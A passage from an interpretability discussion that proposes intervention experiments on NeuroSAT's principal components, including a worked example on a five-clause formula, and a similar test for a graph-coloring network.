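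The reverse experiment keeps only PC1 and PC2 and sets the other 126 directions to their means in every round. If NeuroSAT still solved about 67 percent of the formulas at a density of 4.0, the remaining 2 percent of the variance would be unnecessary for solving them. A drop to 55 percent would be clear evidence that the other directions matter.

Deleting a random direction would be a weak baseline here too. A better control would swap PC1 scores between randomly chosen variables, keeping each literal paired with its negation. The swap would leave the variance unchanged but break the link between each variable and its score. If NeuroSAT continued normally, it could not be relying on those scores.

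The most specific test moves a single variable along PC1. Take the formula from the earlier examples,

G = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄),

with all the variables True, so that x₁ supports the first two clauses. If we move x₁ to the False side of PC1 and ¬x₁ to the True side, those two clauses become unsatisfied. The pull from the relaxation account, half the difference between support and make count, then predicts what should happen next.

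| Variable | Value after the change | Support | Make count | Pull towards its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | False | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ | True | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| x₃ | True | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| x₄ | True | 1 | 1 | 0 |

x₁ should move back towards True and x₃ towards False, x₂ should move half as strongly towards False, and x₄ should stay where it is. If x₁ returns but no other variable responds, PC1 may only display a value that the network stores elsewhere. If x₂ and x₃ respond in these proportions, the network is using the position of x₁ on PC1 to update its neighbors. Researchers would repeat this on many larger formulas and compare it with equally large shifts along other directions.

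A smaller shift could test whether distance represents confidence. In a dense formula, researchers could move a variable with a support of 3 from a distance of 2.9 to 1.0 without changing its sign. Its clauses would still favor the same value, so a network that recomputes support should move it back within a round or two. If the distance also affects decisions, the variable should be easier to flip before it returns.

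In a similar test for coloring, moving a vertex from one corner of the triangle to another should push its neighbors away from the new corner, most easily those with a support of 0. Mirjanić and colleagues' interventions used directions computed from whole graphs. Moving single nodes would instead test the interpretation of individual positions, which the accounts of NeuroSAT and the coloring network depend on.
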